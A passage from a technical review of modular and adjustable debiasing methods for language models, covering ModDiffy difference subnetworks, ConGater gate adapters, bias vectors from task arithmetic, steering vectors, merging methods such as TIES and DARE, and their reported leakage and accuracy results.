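Parallel training works better on BIOS, where it removes 78% of the leakage above chance, compared with 33% for post-hoc training. On FDCL18, post-hoc training works better, removing 63% compared with 41% for parallel. Hauzenberger's team advise caution about FDCL18 because its results vary so much between runs, probably due to the dataset's small size. Kumar and colleagues' figure for debiased fine-tuning on this dataset was 11.5 points lower, so the baseline is also uncertain and ModDiffy's lead over it may not be reliable.

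Hauzenberger and colleagues' claim that ModDiffy outperforms both debiased fine-tuning and the single subnetwork in every configuration holds only if one picks the better of its two versions each time. On BIOS, the post-hoc version, whose debiasing can be switched off exactly, leaks 4.7 points more than debiased fine-tuning.

Post-hoc ModDiffy adds a removable debiasing module to a model already trained on the task, while the single subnetwork learns the task and the debiasing together. With adversarial training, their leakage differs by only 0.8 points on each dataset, so making the debiasing removable has little effect on leakage here.

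Maximum mean discrepancy gave weaker results throughout. On FDCL18, the post-hoc module trained this way lowered leakage by less than two points, which hardly justifies using the module.

### How large the modules are and where they sit

Magnitude pruning limited each module to 1% of BERT-Base's weights, and the sparsity penalty could make it even smaller. The table gives the share of weights that the modules from parallel training change, for the whole model and for selected layers.

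| Part of the model | Gender (PAN16) | Age (PAN16) | Gender (BIOS) | Race (FDCL18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.01% | 1.00% | 0.27% | 0.18% |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0.04% | 7.00% | 0.26% | 0.92% |
| Layer 9 | 0.00% | 0.49% | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| Layer 6 | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.28% | 0.13% |
| Layer 3 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.56% | 0.08% |
| Layer 1 | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.44% | 0.06% |
| Word embeddings | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

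The gender module for PAN16 changes about 11,000 weights and the age module about 1.1 million. Guo's team store each change as a four-byte position and a four-byte value. In that format the gender module takes up about 90 kilobytes and the age module about 9 megabytes, compared with roughly 440 megabytes for BERT-Base.

Hauzenberger's team treat a module's size as a sign of how much has to change to remove an attribute, and they suggest that age is more complex than gender. But size also depends on the dataset, since the gender module for BIOS is 27 times as large as the one for PAN16. The age module also reached its size limit, so it might have been larger under a looser one.

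Layers 10 to 12, near the output, contain about 84% of the weights that the age module changes in the transformer layers. The race module's changes are also concentrated there. The team concludes that the model handles gender mainly in the lower layers. This fits the results for BIOS but not for PAN16, where the last layer has the highest share of changes.

Many modules also change a large share of the last layer's normalisation parameters. Hauzenberger's team think this is because adding a module alters the scale of the final output, which then needs correcting. Two modules could easily interfere with each other in these parameters. For example, if the gender and age modules each lower the same scaling factor from 1.0 to 0.9, adding both modules lowers it to 0.8.

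### Repeated runs choose different weights

In an appendix, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained the same modules five times from different random starting points and counted how many changed weights the runs had in common. They describe the subnetworks as "largely separated". Guo's team compared whole layers and found more agreement. The share of changes in each layer varied across five runs on one task, but the first layer always changed considerably more than the others.

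Many different small weight changes can hide gender about equally well, so there is probably no single set of "gender weights". A retrained gender module is therefore effectively a new module, and an operator needs to retest any combination that worked with the old one.

It may also be possible to train a second module that avoids the weights changed by the first, and *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) gives a reason to expect some benefit. It proves that two weight changes A₁ and A₂ can be combined without interference if they are orthogonal, meaning that the product A₁ᵀA₂ is zero. This product has many more zeros for sparse changes than for LoRA modules, so the paper suggests that sparse changes may interfere less.

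Modules can still interfere when they change different weights. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by two weights in a row, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. The gender module raises the first weight to 1.1, and the age module lowers the second to 0.8. Separately, they change the output by +0.1 and −0.2. Adding these changes to the original output gives 0.9, but the actual output with both modules is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

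*Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts* (2025) measured both effects on ordinary tasks. Averaging sparse modules trained on different tasks caused interference at the weights a task's own module had changed, which reduced performance by 20.61% compared with using that module alone. Changes that other modules made to other weights reduced it by another 13.05%. Having each module change different weights would therefore have avoided only the larger loss.

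### Sparse changes in larger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a separate difference subnetwork for each protected attribute in a larger model and then add several together. Memory may be part of the reason. Diff pruning trains two extra numbers, w and log α, for every weight in the model. A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 billion of these numbers, which take up 64 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the training algorithm needs more memory on top of that.

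Recent methods avoid this problem by choosing which weights to change before training. In *I CAN Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for attention neurons (columns of the attention matrices) whose effect on the layer's output differed consistently between questions the model answered with a stereotype and questions it answered without one. They then trained only those neurons, a total of 5.7 to 12.2 million parameters. Llama 3's accuracy on BBQ rose from 66.6% to 97.4%, and its average on general tests rose from 72.0% to 73.2%. An operator could store the result as a sparse weight difference.

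But it would be a single module for all six categories of bias, because the training data covered them together. The paper's other experiments suggest that separate modules would affect one another. Switching off the neurons found for any one category made answers more biased in all the others. In Mistral, the neurons found with gender questions had the strongest effect in every category, including age and disability. This overlap would be useful for reducing all bias at once, but it would make gender and age harder to control separately.

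Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, use a scaled mask that needs no training:

W′ = W ⊙ (1 + αM)

Here α sets the strength of the edit and is unrelated to the α in diff pruning. The mask M marks 4% of the weights in each matrix. An α of −1 sets the marked weights to zero, −0.5 halves them, and −1.25 reverses their sign and shrinks them to a quarter of their size. To choose the weights, the team gave each model 25 questions about gender, once with an instruction to answer in a sexist way and once with an instruction to answer fairly. They selected large weights whose inputs were much more active under the sexist instruction.

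Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the masks reduced the share of sexist answers to sexist instructions from 57.9% to 24.3%. A system prompt asking for fairness reduced it to 30.2%, and the masks and prompt together reduced it to 11.9%. The masks also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and made the Llama and Qwen models worse at following harmless instructions about style. These results concern obedience to sexist instructions, so they don't show whether the masks also weaken stereotypes that appear without such instructions.

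The team built a separate mask against instructed lying, but their main results don't include a model with both masks. Even on its own, the sexism mask made Llama more honest when ordered to lie. It is also unclear how to combine two scaled masks. If both halve the same weight, multiplying the factors leaves a quarter of it, while adding the two changes reduces it to zero.

Other recent methods are less like a set of switchable modules. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) permanently deletes some of a model's weights to compress it and adjusts the rest so that the compression amplifies bias less. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) suppresses neurons only when needed during a conversation, because a fixed mask may suppress too much.

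A module that works in one setting may also fail in another. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) deleted neurons and attention heads to reduce racial bias in language models. Average bias came close to 0 when the test context matched the one used to choose the neurons. Deleting neurons chosen using financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%. An operator may therefore need a separate race module for each use, which weakens the case for training a module once and sharing it.

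### Adding an attribute and switching everything off

With ModDiffy, the operator stores one difference subnetwork per protected attribute, and these can in principle cover every combination of attributes without extra storage. Ten modules at the 1% limit contain 11 million weight changes in total, which take up about 88 megabytes, far less than DAM's fusion layers would need. However, each ModDiffy module is trained with one task's loss and task head, so a new task needs a new set of modules. ADELE's adapters don't have this limitation.

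Adding an attribute after post-hoc training requires only one new module, because the core model, the task head and the other modules stay the same. After parallel training, the operator can either repeat the whole process or freeze the core model and train the new module post-hoc. Whichever way the existing modules were trained, training only the new one is enough only if the modules still work when added together. Hauzenberger's team tested only one such sum, gender plus age on PAN16.

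Once the operator has added modules to the weights, the model can run only one combination at a time, so requests that need different combinations have to take turns or use separate copies. If the modules were trained post hoc, switching them all off restores the original task model exactly, provided the operator has kept the original values of the changed weights. Subtracting the modules instead can leave small rounding errors.

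## Gates that set the strength of debiasing

An operator can control debiasing by choosing which modules run and how strongly each one acts. Most of the schemes above offer only the first choice. Some recent systems make that choice automatically for each input. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026), for example, debiases an image search only when the best match seems to depend on a demographic attribute. *EquiSteer* (2026), a debiasing method for image generators, has an adjustable threshold, but it only determines whether debiasing runs for a given prompt.

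Adjustable strength is useful when full debiasing lowers accuracy too much. Without it, an operator who wants five levels of debiasing has to train and store five modules.

### How ConGater works

Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, introduced ConGater, short for "Controllable Gate Adapter". It sits after each transformer layer and multiplies every number in the layer's output, h, by a factor between 0 and 1. A small bottleneck network computes these factors from h itself, so different texts get different gates:

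v = W₂ · tanh(W₁ · h + b₁) + b₂

g = t-sigmoid(v)

output = h ⊙ g

The function t-sigmoid, short for "trajectory sigmoid", contains the dial:

t-sigmoid(x) = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eˣ)

The operator sets ω between 0 and 1. For x = −2, the fraction 1/(1 + eˣ) is 0.881. At ω = 0.5 the logarithm is 0.585, so the gate is 1 − 0.585 × 0.881 ≈ 0.48.

| x | Gate at ω = 0 | Gate at ω = 0.5 | Gate at ω = 1 |
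|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

At ω = 0 every gate is 1 and the module does nothing. At ω = 1 the function is the ordinary sigmoid, σ(x). In between, the formula is a weighted average of the two:

t-sigmoid(x) = (1 − s) · 1 + s · σ(x), where s = log₂(ω + 1)

When ω is halfway through its range, s is 0.585, so the gate is at more than half strength. This is exact only in the first layer, because earlier gates change the inputs to later layers, so v also changes with ω there.

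### Training at the two ends of the dial

In each training round, Masoudian's team first set ω to 0 and train the model on the task. They then set ω to 1, freeze the model and train the gate on the task loss plus a debiasing loss. This is parallel training, as in ModDiffy. ConGater also has a post-hoc version.

Training uses only the gate values 0 and 1, so it takes about as much compute as training one ordinary debiasing module. The settings in between therefore rely on interpolation. No training loss measures whether a gate at ω = 0.5 hides some of the information, or whether later layers can work with half-gated vectors.

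Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, avoid this problem by drawing a random strength, α, for each training batch. They train two complete sets of weights, w₁ for accuracy and w₂ for accuracy plus fairness, and run the mixture (1 − α) · w₁ + α · w₂. This doubles the memory needed, and training took 36% longer on average. They tested the method on tabular data and images, not text. It produces one adjustable model, not a removable module.

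### Classification results

The classification experiments used parallel training and gradient reversal on the BIOS, FDCL18 and PAN16 datasets. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then leakage, both as percentages averaged over three runs. ConGater is at full strength.

| Model and set-up | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, race | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 84.6 / 67.3 | 81.0 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 69.6 | 93.6 / 42.3 |
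| BERT-Base, debiased fine-tuning | 84.0 / 60.8 | 81.0 / 84.4 | 92.4 / 59.8 | 92.4 / 31.3 |
| BERT-Base, debiased adapter | 84.2 / 61.9 | 79.8 / 75.6 | 92.2 / 54.2 | 92.1 / 21.7 |
| BERT-Base, ConGater | 85.0 / 58.7 | 81.0 / 67.5 | 93.8 / 55.3 | 93.8 / 21.3 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 84.5 / 66.2 | 80.6 / 93.2 | 98.5 / 63.6 | 98.5 / 22.7 |
| RoBERTa, debiased fine-tuning | 84.1 / 61.6 | 80.5 / 83.6 | 98.2 / 52.0 | 98.2 / 24.1 |
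| RoBERTa, debiased adapter | 84.0 / 62.9 | 80.0 / 79.7 | 98.1 / 53.7 | 98.0 / 22.3 |
| RoBERTa, ConGater | 84.8 / 61.4 | 81.4 / 73.9 | 98.4 / 55.4 | 98.4 / 22.2 |
| BERT-Mini, fine-tuned | 82.4 / 65.7 | 79.9 / 92.4 | 91.5 / 65.4 | 91.5 / 40.9 |
| BERT-Mini, debiased fine-tuning | 81.7 / 60.4 | 79.3 / 81.4 | 90.3 / 58.6 | 90.3 / 27.9 |
| BERT-Mini, debiased adapter | 82.1 / 61.4 | 80.7 / 75.9 | 81.3 / 53.1 | 81.1 / 21.7 |
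| BERT-Mini, ConGater | 81.7 / 59.2 | 81.9 / 62.5 | 90.2 / 56.4 | 89.9 / 21.8 |

ConGater has the lowest leakage in eight of the twelve comparisons. Its clearest lead is on FDCL18, where it leaks 5.8 to 13.4 points less than the debiased adapter. On PAN16 gender, the debiased adapter leaks less in all three models. Masoudian and colleagues state that ConGater beats the fine-tuned baselines on every dataset and model, but with RoBERTa, debiased fine-tuning reduced PAN16 gender leakage to 52.0%, compared with 55.4% for ConGater. RoBERTa's age result is weak evidence about debiasing, because ordinary fine-tuning already left age leakage near the 20% chance level.

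Accuracy in BERT-Base is at least as high as with ordinary fine-tuning. In BERT-Mini, it is slightly lower on BIOS and PAN16, perhaps because a small network mixes task and attribute information more closely.

The comparison with adapters is not quite equal, because ConGater works on a model whose weights were all trained on the task, whereas the adapter baselines learn it with a small module. This probably explains the nine-point accuracy gap on PAN16 in BERT-Mini, where an adapter trained without any debiasing also reached only about 81.5%. The baselines do not include DAM or ModDiffy. Their published figures can't safely be used instead, because Masoudian's team report the average of five probes, while Kumar's and Hauzenberger's teams report the best one.

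### What happens between off and full strength

Masoudian's team tested the intermediate settings by training new probes at each value of ω. For every dataset and attribute, leakage fell continuously as ω rose to 1, while accuracy stayed roughly level. So the interpolation controls average leakage when one gate is running.

For any one person, though, the label has to flip at some value of ω. In one BIOS example, the model mistook a female physician for a nurse at ω = 0 but labelled her correctly at higher values. It labelled another female physician correctly at first, then as a nurse as ω rose. Such changes partly cancel out in the average, so accuracy can stay stable even when many individual decisions change.

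### The search experiment

The search experiment gives exact figures for partial settings. It used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to rank passages for 215 queries where gender bias in the results would be a concern. The debiasing loss, weighted by λ, rewarded the model for ranking gender-neutral passages higher.

Search quality is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on, or 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. The fairness score compares the neutrality of the top ten with the highest neutrality possible from reordering a background set of passages.

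| Set-up | Search quality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, λ = 0 | 0.234 | 0.904 |
| Full fine-tuning, λ = 5 | 0.183 | 0.943 |
| Full fine-tuning, λ = 20 | 0.079 | 0.972 |
| Adapter, λ = 0 | 0.230 | 0.898 |
| Adapter, λ = 5 | 0.147 | 0.933 |
| Adapter, λ = 20 | 0.023 | 0.965 |
| ConGater, ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
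| ConGater, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |

At almost equal fairness, full-strength ConGater kept 2.1 times the search quality of full fine-tuning and about seven times that of the adapter. At the intermediate setting of 0.8, it also did better than full fine-tuning with the same fairness, which scored 0.183. All four ConGater rows come from the same trained system, while each baseline row required its own training run.

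Some of this advantage may come from the training schedule. ConGater's ranker was trained for search before the gate was added, whereas each baseline was trained for search and debiasing together. The experiment did not test an ordinary adapter added to the finished ranker, which would show how much the gate itself contributes. Full debiasing with ConGater still reduced search quality by 28%.

The control's effects grow faster near the top of its range, although Masoudian and colleagues describe it as linear. Raising the setting from 0 to 0.8 produces 58% of the fairness gain and 39% of the loss in quality. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 produces the remaining 42% of the gain and 61% of the loss. An operator would need to measure this curve for each task before choosing a setting, because the curve can't be inferred from the setting alone.

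### Multiplying gates

To control two attributes, Masoudian and colleagues propose giving each its own gate and dial, and multiplying the gates element by element:

output = h ⊙ g_gender ⊙ g_age

Gates can be applied in any order, unlike stacked adapters. Setting ω = 0 makes a gate equal to 1, so it has no effect on the product and, unlike in a fusion layer, there are no blending weights to readjust. Two gates also can't change a number's sign, unlike two added weight changes.

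The weakness is that the signal shrinks as it passes through successive gates. If each gate has a value of 0.7, two gates leave 0.49 of the signal, three leave 0.34 and ten leave 0.03. The next layer's normalisation step can partly repair a uniform loss, but not one that affects some numbers in the signal much more than others.

Turning the dials down helps only partly. If both gates are 0.7 at full strength for one number in the vector, setting both dials to 0.46 raises each gate to about 0.84, and their product returns to about 0.7. But another number might carry only gender information, with a gender gate of 0.1 at full strength and an age gate that leaves it unchanged. At the lower setting, its gender gate rises to 0.51, which could leave much more gender information in the vector.

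The only direct test combined gender and age on PAN16, and the team calls its results preliminary.

Results from larger models give reason for caution about gates trained separately. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors, which are fixed directions added to a layer's output to change a model's behaviour. A small trained gate sets how much of each vector to add, based on the layer's output. In nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, they combined steering for an output language with steering for a behaviour such as formality, truthfulness or bias, and scored whether the answer met both requirements and stayed relevant.

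| How the strengths were set | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths, tuned separately | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first one frozen | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Prompting, without steering | 72.4 |

Separately trained gates did worse than prompting the model. Training only the second gate recovered most of the lost performance, which is encouraging for an operator who wants to add an attribute without changing the old modules. The figures can't be applied directly to ConGater, because these gates add vectors rather than multiply outputs and no combination included two social biases.

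### Adjustable debiasing in larger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a larger language model several multiplicative gates with a separately adjustable strength for each protected attribute. Steering vectors come closest. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed eight for Mistral 7B, one for each kind of bias in BBQ except sexual orientation, which had too few questions. The person running the model multiplies a vector by a coefficient and adds the result to the output of a middle layer.

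On average, a coefficient of 1.6 worked best on validation questions. It raised BBQ accuracy by 13.6% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 3.8%. Above 1.6, BBQ accuracy fell too. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found a similar peak for political bias. With its best method, bias on social issues in English fell by 50% at a strength of 1.0, and higher strengths reduced it less. In *CogBias* (2026), by contrast, stronger steering steadily reduced cognitive biases, though larger reductions could lower general ability. An operator therefore can't assume that a higher setting will reduce bias further.

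According to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), steering every input with the same strength can over-correct one input and under-correct another. The paper's method scales the correction by how far each input already points in the biased direction.

In Cui and colleagues' recommender system, trained gates alone set the strength of debiasing. On film recommendations, removing gender, age and occupation together cut their leakage measure from 17.8 to 0.17, where 0 is chance. The system's first choice was right 56.1% of the time, down from 58.0% before debiasing. The paper describes the gates as acting more strongly on attributes that still leak, but they are trained only on the recommendation loss, which includes nothing to make them do so.

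### Who should set the dial?

Masoudian and colleagues want to give both end users and practitioners a "control knob", arguing that preferences vary between people and requirements vary between queries. They also see the knob as a form of explanation, because a user can watch a prediction change as gender information is removed.

Other researchers argue that someone further from the individual decision should set the strength. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) assigns the choice to the system's administrators. In its example, fairness guidelines become stricter a few months after a company launches a language model, and the company needs to comply without retraining it. Han and colleagues point to differences between regional laws, and to medical uses such as cancer prediction, where they think accuracy should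 come first. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which does not deal with bias, has the provider raise the strength of a safety module when a session looks suspicious.

These arguments suit different uses. A user's preference is a reasonable guide for that user's own search results, but a poor one in hiring, where the person who sets the strength is not the person the decision affects. A legal minimum is no use if every user can set the strength below it.

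A gate that can raise fairness can also lower it. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge this and name misuse in job recommendation as a danger of their method. The ability to turn debiasing off adds little to the danger, since a deployer could always run an ordinary biased model. Partial settings create a newer problem, because a company could truthfully say that it uses debiasing while running it at ω = 0.1. It could also use different settings for different applicants. As the example of the two physicians shows, the setting can change which occupation the model assigns, so an auditor would need a record of ω for each decision.

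A provider that runs the model on its own servers can enforce a minimum setting. Someone who holds the weights can ignore that minimum and could try values outside the intended range. At ω = −0.5, the gate for x = −2 becomes 1.88, which amplifies a number that the gate was trained to suppress. Siddique and colleagues' coefficient, by contrast, is designed to allow negative values.

### Storage, retraining and exact removal

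ConGater needs one gate module per protected attribute and task. The bottleneck had 64 dimensions for PAN16 and 384 for BIOS, which gives the module 1.2 and 7.1 million parameters, respectively, in BERT-Base. One module covers every debiasing strength, and because the model computes the gates as it runs, requests with different strengths can share one copy of the model.

If separately trained gates work when multiplied, the operator can add an attribute by training one new gate. Otherwise, the operator has to train the new gate with the old ones active, or retrain them all.

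Setting every dial to 0 removes the gates' effect exactly. After post-hoc training, this restores the original task model, as the matching search scores at ω = 0 suggest. It is less clear whether this also works after parallel training. The published algorithm freezes all task parameters while the gate trains, but according to the accompanying text, the debiasing loss indirectly affects the task head. If the task head does change, the operator also needs to keep one trained without debiasing to restore the original model.

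## Adding and merging weight changes in large language models

An operator can also adjust the strength of debiasing by multiplying a stored weight change by a number before adding it to the model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) turned this into a general technique. It subtracts a model's original weights, θ, from its weights after fine-tuning, and calls the difference a task vector:

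V = θ_tuned − θ

θ_new = θ + λV

Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, λ = 0.5 moves the weights halfway there, and a negative λ moves them in the opposite direction. In the paper's experiments, subtracting a vector made a model worse at the chosen task and changed little else, while adding several vectors could improve performance on several tasks at once. Modular debiasing would need subtraction to weaken a bias and addition to combine attributes.

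### Training a biased model in order to subtract it

Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi (2024), in *Bias Vector*, applied the subtraction to stereotypes in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa:

1. They took fill-in-the-blank sentences from StereoSet and filled each blank with the stereotyped word.
2. They trained the model to predict hidden words in these sentences, going through the data 30 times so that it would overfit to the stereotypes.
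3. They subtracted the original weights from the biased model's weights to get the bias vector, V.
4. They computed the debiased model as θ − λV, leaving the normalisation parameters alone.

If the biased training moves a weight from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, the debiased model gets 0.7 at λ = 1.

ModDiffy's training loss is computed on the same model that the operator will later run, whereas Shirafuji's method computes no loss on θ − λV, the model it produces. It assumes that if changing the weights in one direction makes the model more biased, changing them in the opposite direction makes it less biased, which is plausible for small changes but doubtful for large ones. The method needs no demographic labels, swapped word pairs or task data, but its bias vector is dense, so it takes up as much space as the model itself.

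*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) uses the same subtraction and notes that earlier work had mostly applied it to toxicity, an easier problem. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that probes or activation steering could supply the vector instead, which would avoid the need to train a deliberately biased model.

### One vector per bias, or one for all

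Shirafuji and colleagues made one vector for each of four kinds of bias and another from all the sentences together. They measured bias with SEAT, a version of WEAT that uses sentences. The table gives the average effect size across gender, race and religion tests, where 0 means no bias.

| Vector subtracted | λ | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.733 |
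| Race | 1 | 0.646 | 0.663 | 0.657 |
| Profession | 1 | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| Gender | 1 | 0.653 | 0.736 | 0.672 |
| Religion | 1 | 0.652 | 0.735 | 0.671 |
| All four together | 1 | 0.447 | 0.534 | 0.570 |
| All four together | 10 | 0.446 | 0.311 | 0.272 |
| All four together | 100 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.411 |

At λ = 1 the pooled vector did much better than any single one. The training settings may explain most of this gap, which would otherwise count against modular debiasing. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was scheduled to rise steadily over the first 10,000 updates. With 128 sentences per update, 30 passes through the 996 gender sentences take only about 240 updates, while 30 passes through the pooled data take about 2,000. The learning rate summed over all updates was therefore roughly 70 times larger for the pooled model, so its weights could change much more,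 and the gender vector may have been too short to have any effect.

The table fits this reading. The gender and religion vectors came from the least text, and their scores are almost the same in each model. That would happen if neither vector had much effect and some other difference between the runs caused the gap from the top row.

A larger coefficient makes up for a short vector. At λ = 100, the gender vector halved BERT's score on the gender tests, from 0.621 to 0.310. The pooled vector at λ = 1 had barely changed that score (0.617), so its benefit in BERT came from race and religion. The paper doesn't report how well BERT handled ordinary tasks with the gender vector at λ = 100. This omission matters because the pooled vector at λ = 100 cut BERT's average on GLUE from 0.776 to 0.367. Shirafuji's team concluded that such a model scores well on bias because it can no longer tell stereotyped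 sentences from others. Even at λ = 10, all three models scored 0 on CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

The team also warned against subtracting overlapping vectors. "Engineers are male" expresses both a profession stereotype and a gender stereotype, so subtracting both vectors could remove the same association twice and overcorrect. They did not test any such pair.

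### Sign conflicts, TIES and DARE

TIES and DARE are the best-known attempts to stop modules from cancelling each other out when they push a weight in opposite directions. Suppose a gender module and an age module each change the same three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender module | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Age module | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Plain sum | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
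| TIES, keeping each module's two largest changes | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| DARE, one random draw | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

TIES first sets each module's smallest changes to zero, here the −0.1 and the +0.1. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the changes with that sign. On the second weight, the gender module's +0.5 outweighs the age module's −0.3, so TIES keeps the full +0.5 and discards the −0.3. This may be a good trade-off for ordinary skills, but in debiasing it could leave age information in place because the gender module happened to make larger changes.

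DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, so if it drops half, it doubles the other half. In this draw it dropped the gender module's +0.5 and the age module's +0.1. Another draw could have kept both changes to the second weight and doubled the conflict. On average, DARE gives the same result as the plain sum, so it helps only if a module has enough redundant changes that losing some at random doesn't matter.

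On ordinary tasks, neither TIES nor DARE has a consistent advantage. Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, merged large collections of modules and tested the result on ten benchmarks. TIES averaged 62.9% in Mistral 7B, against 61.9% for plain averaging, but was slightly worse in Microsoft's Phi-3 (66.9% against 67.2%). Adding DARE to TIES or to task arithmetic changed each average by only 0.1 points.

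### Seven merging methods and one bias vector

In *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*, Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025) tested seven merging methods on 13 open GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They combined StereoSet's race, profession, gender and religion sentences into one bias vector per model, so their results do not directly apply to choosing which attributes to debias on demand.

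Their procedure merges the original model with a "bias-inverted" one, θ − V. When the merge is a plain weighted average, this is the bias-vector method again:

(1 − α) · θ + α · (θ − V) = θ − αV

The match is approximate, because they first rescaled the inverted model to the same overall length as the original. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.5. In earlier tests on the smallest GPT-2, the CoLA score fell from 0.449 to 0.362 at α = 0.5 and to 0.050 at α = 1.

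They measured bias with BBQ and two tests of generated text: BOLD, which rates how favourably a model writes about different groups, and HONEST, which counts offensive words in completions about them. Weighted averaging and SLERP, which moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line, reduced bias modestly on all three. Nearswap, which blends weights more where the two models are similar, usually reduced it further, though not for Qwen on HONEST. TIES and two other methods sometimes overshot, with BBQ scores reaching −1, which means every answer other than "unknown" went against the stereotype.

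The next table shows the drop in performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, averaged over all the models at α = 0.5. ReCoRD tests reading comprehension, and COPA tests whether a model can choose the more likely of two causes or effects.

| Method | ReCoRD | COPA | Mean of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.613 |
| Weighted average | 0.823 | 0.748 | 0.600 |
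| Nearswap | 0.788 | 0.713 | 0.585 |
| SLERP | 0.755 | 0.660 | 0.566 |
| NuSLERP (SLERP applied part by part) | 0.532 | 0.625 | 0.507 |
| Karcher mean (a midpoint on a curved surface) | 0.252 | 0.592 | 0.468 |
| DELLA (random dropping that favours large changes) | 0.272 | 0.573 | 0.466 |
| TIES | 0.214 | 0.570 | 0.456 |

With the last three methods, models did very poorly at reading comprehension and scored only slightly above chance on COPA. Their overshooting on BBQ may therefore result from damage to the models, as with the large coefficients in BERT.

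This is a poor test of TIES, however. One of the two merged models is the original, so there is only one weight change and nothing for it to conflict with. The coefficient also seems to have had no effect for some methods. TIES, Nearswap and the Karcher mean have exactly the same scores at 0.1 as at 0.5 on all eight tasks, and DELLA's are nearly the same. The survey therefore compares these four methods at one fixed setting with the others at a range of strengths.

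Shirafuji and colleagues recommend SLERP with α between 0.2 and 0.3, but their reasons are inconsistent. They write in one place that it reduces bias less than weighted averaging does, and in another that it reduces bias more.

### Vectors for groups of people

Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, did combine several vectors, but with a different aim. They split a hate-speech dataset by gender group and by race group, fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on each group's texts, and added the resulting vectors to the original model, all scaled by the same coefficient. They consider the classifier fairer when the rates at which it flags texts and makes errors differ less between groups.

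For gender, coefficients above about 0.3 kept accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning and usually narrowed both gaps. At the coefficients that gave the best training accuracy, fairness improved over ordinary fine-tuning for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight race groups.

The team also added single vectors to a model already fine-tuned on everyone's data. The vector for men steadily narrowed both gaps as its coefficient rose. The one for women made the classifier more accurate for trans women, but fairness for men tended to get worse. The vector for Native Americans left accuracy stable and widened both gaps. These vectors aren't debiasing modules, because each comes from training on a task with one group's data, not from removing bias. But the results show that an operator can't predict from a vector's label which groups it will help. The smaller groups also had little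 data, with 153 texts about Native Americans compared with 2,057 about women.

*Fuse to Forget* (2023) trained one classifier with a gender bias and another with an age bias on PAN16, then merged them, moving the weights gradually from one to the other. In between, both biases were weaker and accuracy held up. The paper explores the explanation that merging preserves what models share and weakens what only one of them has learned. This helps when averaging biased models, but the same effect could weaken debiasing modules, since only one of the merged models has the gender module's contribution.

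### LoRA

A dense vector for a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so developers usually train LoRA modules instead. LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation", freezes a weight matrix W and learns its change as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

If W is an n × m matrix, then B is n × r and A is r × m, where the rank r is small. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 8, B and A together have 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

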